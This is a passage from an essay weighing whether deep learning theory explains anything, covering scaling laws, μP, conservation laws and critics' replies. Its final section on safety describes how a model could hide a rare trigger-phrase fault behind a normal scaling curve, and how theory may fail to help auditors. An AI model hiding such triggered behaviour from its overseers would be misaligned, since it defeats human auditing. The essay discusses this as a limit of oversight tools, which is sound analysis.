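Whether the objection succeeds depends partly on what counts as understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* covers three accounts. One requires an explanation to give the mechanism. On the kairetic account, an explanation identifies the factors that made a difference to the outcome, so an effective theory that drops irrelevant detail loses nothing. On the interventionist account, associated with James Woodward, an explanation shows what would happen if someone changed something. Woodward (1997)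 distinguishes laws of nature from invariant relationships, which stay the same while other things change, so a relationship can explain without holding everywhere.

Applied to the programme, Woodward's account suggests asking what each main result predicts about a change that nobody has tried.

| Result | Untried change | What it predicts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla's loss formula | A larger compute budget | Best network size and loss | The constants for a different kind of text |
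| Threshold at 2/η | A new learning rate | Where the sharpness settles | Whether it will rise that far |
| Central flows | A new network, trained on the full batch | The average path of the weights | Training on small random batches |
| Critical starting weights | A new activation function | The variance that keeps signals stable | How well the network will perform |
| μP | A wider network | That the best learning rate hardly moves | What that learning rate is |
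| Cagnetta and colleagues' theory of text statistics | A new collection of text | The data exponent | The parameter exponent |
| Two bits per parameter | More facts to store | The size of network needed | Text full of useless material |

Every row has an entry in the third column, so none of these results merely summarizes old data. They differ in how many kinds of change they cover. Chinchilla's formula handles changes in two quantities, but its constants need refitting when the text changes. The theory of text statistics covers a change of text, although the paper that proposes it tests it only in small experiments.

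A conservation law described by Simon and colleagues does better than any of these. In deep linear networks, researchers noticed that a certain difference between the weights of neighbouring layers hardly changed during training. The smallest case has two weights, with output f = VU. For squared error and a target y, let r = f − y. A step of gradient descent changes U by −ηrV and V by −ηrU, so

$$U_{\text{new}}^2 - V_{\text{new}}^2 = (1-\eta^2r^2)\,(U^2-V^2)$$

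With infinitesimal steps, U² − V² stays constant. With finite steps it shrinks by an amount the formula also gives, which for an error of 1 is 1 per cent per step at η = 0.1 and 0.01 per cent at η = 0.01. The conservation comes from a symmetry, since multiplying U by any nonzero number and dividing V by the same number leaves the output unchanged. Theorists then looked for other symmetries and found conserved quantities in ReLU networks, in layers that rescale their inputs, and in attention. Symmetries can therefore be used to predict which quantities a network will conserve before anyone has measured them.

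Henk de Regt sets a different standard in *Scientific understanding* (2015), where understanding a phenomenon means being able to use a theory to predict how the system will behave. The theory has to be intelligible to the scientists who use it, but it need not be true, so idealized and even fictional models can provide understanding. One of his criteria, mentioned in the Brain Inspired podcast episode *BI 225 Henk De Regt*, is that scientists can make qualitative predictions with the theory without doing the calculation. The valley picture of the edge of stability easily meets this criterion, because anyone who has grasped it can see that a larger learning rate will push training towards flatter regions. Chinchilla's formula meets it less well, because it doesn't explain why the loss falls as it does.

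De Regt's and Woodward's accounts treat competing mechanisms differently. If someone repeated rare kinds of document until skills appeared with more even frequencies in the training and test text, the skills model predicts that loss would fall more slowly as networks grow, while strong superposition predicts that the exponent for width would stay near 1. Both pictures are intelligible, so on de Regt's account a researcher could gain some understanding from either. On Woodward's account at most one of them explains scaling in a given network, and the experiment could show which. Having several explanations for one curve is therefore a serious gap for anyone who wants Woodward's kind of explanation, but experiments can close it.

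de Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, add that the standard of intelligibility depends on context and changes over time. A field theorist may find the expansion in 1/n illuminating where an engineer sees only algebra, so some of the disagreement about whether the programme explains anything may come from differences in training.

### Retrodiction and the choice of phenomena

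Retrodiction can be strong evidence. Bohr's calculation of the constant in Balmer's formula, for example, was convincing because he fitted no constants to the spectrum. Retrodiction is weaker evidence when a theory has a free parameter for every fact it recovers, as several explanations of the scaling exponents do.

The programme has also made some predictions, so the charge that it only explains known results is too strong. Varma and colleagues predicted ungrokking before they observed it, and the threshold at 2/η still holds when the learning rate changes mid-run. However, papers that explain an effect after someone else has found it outnumber such cases.

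Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, think many of those effects don't need an explanation of their own. They take three popular puzzles:

- Double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as a network gets more parameters. It generally doesn't appear in scaling experiments on language models, probably because ordinary training includes enough regularization to prevent it.
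- Grokking, which mostly occurs on small algorithmic datasets, or elsewhere when experimenters greatly inflate the starting weights.
- The lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains a small one that could be trained alone to the same accuracy. Researchers originally found the small network by training the large one first, which defeats the purpose.

By June 2025 the three papers that introduced these puzzles had 7,272 citations between them. Jeffares and van der Schaar propose using such effects to test broad theories instead of inventing a narrow hypothesis for each effect. They argue that one of two equally accurate explanations may be more valuable because it carries over to other settings. They also recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish a prediction before running the experiment. This would answer the charge of retrodiction, and it would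 have made clear which of Allen-Zhu's results on Canon layers were predictions.

Jeffares and van der Schaar judge observations by their usefulness, which conflicts with Liu's proposal to publish observations that have no use yet. They would ask whether each one teaches anything beyond itself. A compromise is possible, because Liu's experiments are small enough to publish before anyone knows whether they do, but a field with only Liu's standard would produce many more puzzles like grokking.

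### Results that trial and error could have found

Trial and error could in principle find any setting that a theory recommends, but it can take many experiments. A simple version of the scaling problem has three groups of weights (input, hidden and output), each with a starting variance and a learning rate that may depend on width. If each of these six quantities could scale as one of three powers of the width, there would be 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and an engineer would have to try each at several widths. A cleverer search would need fewer experiments, but the engineer still would not know whether the winning combination would work at a width she had not tried.

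LawrenceC's point that simple toy models would have been enough is a better argument against heavy mathematics than against the programme. In his replies to readers of the review, he notes that Greg Yang, who developed μP, himself derived much of it from a toy model of a multi-layer linear network. He adds that toy models of superposition used far less mathematics than Yang did and led to tools that at least one leading AI laboratory uses. A toy model that gives the right rule for scaling a learning rate is a simplified theory of the kind physicists favour.

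The rule for changing the batch size is another case where theory added something to practice. Engineers found that when they double the batch size, they can usually get almost the same result by doubling the learning rate and taking half as many steps. Theorists explained this by treating stochastic gradient descent as a smooth path with random noise. Simon and colleagues report that in 2022 Malladi and colleagues extended the theory to adaptive optimizers such as Adam, which divide each gradient by its recent typical size, and obtained a different rule.

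A rough argument shows why. With small batches the gradient is mostly noise, whose size falls as 1/√B for a batch of B examples. Adam divides by this size, so a learning rate η acts like an ordinary learning rate proportional to η√B. Keeping the ordinary rate proportional to B then requires

$$\eta\sqrt{B} \propto B, \qquad \eta \propto \sqrt{B}$$

When the batch size increases 16-fold, the learning rate should increase 16-fold with plain gradient descent but only 4-fold with Adam. Someone who knew only the original rule of thumb would have had no reason to expect this difference.

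LawrenceC soon partly changed his mind. In *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, he explains that he had thought of μP as one brilliant person's achievement until he read the earlier work behind it. In that work, a team at Google Brain tracked how signals travel through random networks, layer by layer, with the same kind of calculation that gives the critical starting weights. He now credits this tradition with cumulative progress and experimentally confirmed predictions. He still thinks we are far from an established theory that explains why large networks generalize, why particular architectures work and which features they learn.

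### How much to expect by now

*The Paper That Killed Deep Learning Theory*, another of LawrenceC's posts, prompted the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob to argue that a theory explains only tiny fractions of what people observe until its parts reach a critical mass. He asked readers to imagine people who fear that the sun will destroy the earth and have only the physics of the 1930s. They would be wrong, he said, to reject that physics because it could not explain the sun even approximately.

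LawrenceC replied that physicists before the Second World War already knew what the sun was made of, how it generated energy, how the mass, brightness and temperature of stars were related, and roughly how long stars last. They had also proposed two possible end states for the sun. He counts scaling laws as deep learning's version of the relations among stars' properties, and infinite-width limits as rudimentary versions of the proposed end states. He sees almost nothing that corresponds to the sun's composition or source of energy, which for him would be an account of how gradient descent produces capable systems. He wants more research on theory, but he thinks any ambitious approach should have either a clear new insight, as relativity did, or striking experimental results.

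Vaintrob's candidate for such an insight is that the neural tangent kernel and its corrections expand around a trivial theory, in which the hidden layers do nothing new, although richer starting points exist and behave better. This fits the evidence that finite-width corrections fail badly when the data outnumber the neurons.

### A theory of data

Another reader of the review argued instead that if sophisticated theory of the learning process explains so little about the best language models, what matters is probably in the data. Writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody can yet derive this from the three tasks' loss functions alone. Theorists therefore can't predict how far training on one task will help with another.

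LawrenceC answered that researchers had known since the random-label experiment of 2016 that theories of generalization must refer to the data. But he also thought the learning process matters, since a rock doesn't generalize, whatever data it is given. And if theories of learning have been useless in practice, he saw no reason to assume that a theory of data would do better.

Simon and colleagues say the field needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it, and they count both as parts of learning mechanics. How much each matters depends on the question. The training text strongly affects the scaling exponents, so a theory of them must include the data. The threshold at 2/η does not depend on the data, although the speed at which a network reaches it does.

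### Safety and the algorithm inside a model

Simon and colleagues also claim that their theory would help make AI safer. They argue that governments will probably have to regulate AI in some form, and that it is hard to regulate a technology nobody can clearly describe. They respond to the suggestion that AI systems will work out the theory themselves by arguing that safety will still require some human oversight, and that a theory people can read would give the overseers a starting point.

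They expect the theory to help mainly through mechanistic interpretability. They compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. Interpretability researchers often assume, for example, that a feature is a direction in the space of a layer's values, that a circuit (a group of features that work together) sits in particular parts of the network, and that each feature matters for only a small share of inputs. A theory might derive these assumptions from training and the data, or show where they fail.

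LawrenceC objects that learning mechanics offers no hope of finding the algorithm that a particular network has learned, and so can't serve as a rigorous tool for auditing that network. In a later exchange with readers, he agreed that μP, the theory's main practical success, is probably not relevant to safety.

A small calculation supports him on aggregate statistics. Suppose a model behaves normally except after a phrase that appears once in a million tokens, where its loss is 10 higher than it should be. Its average loss rises by 0.00001. Besiroglu and colleagues could read the losses in the Chinchilla data only to about 0.01, which is a thousand times larger, so two models could lie on the same scaling curve even if one had such a fault. The rate of correct answers can also mislead, since nearly a third of the correct answers that Puduppully and colleagues' network gave to long problems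 came with invalid solutions.

Proponents concede much of this. Simon and colleagues say that learning mechanics is too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own, so they want the two fields to work together. Their kernel methods for tracing outputs to training examples do apply to individual models, but they identify influential examples rather than the algorithm a model runs.

Modular addition suggests that a theory of training can sometimes predict the algorithm a network learns, and not only its loss. Interpretability researchers found that networks trained on this task can represent numbers as angles, so that adding two numbers modulo 97 becomes turning a dial with 97 positions. Theorists then studied why training would produce this solution. In his exchange with LawrenceC, Vaintrob says that mean-field theory, which describes the whole population of neurons in a wide network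 that learns features, reproduces the correct algorithm, and that the neural tangent kernel does not. To help an auditor, a theory would have to predict the algorithm for a task whose solution nobody has already found by looking inside the network.
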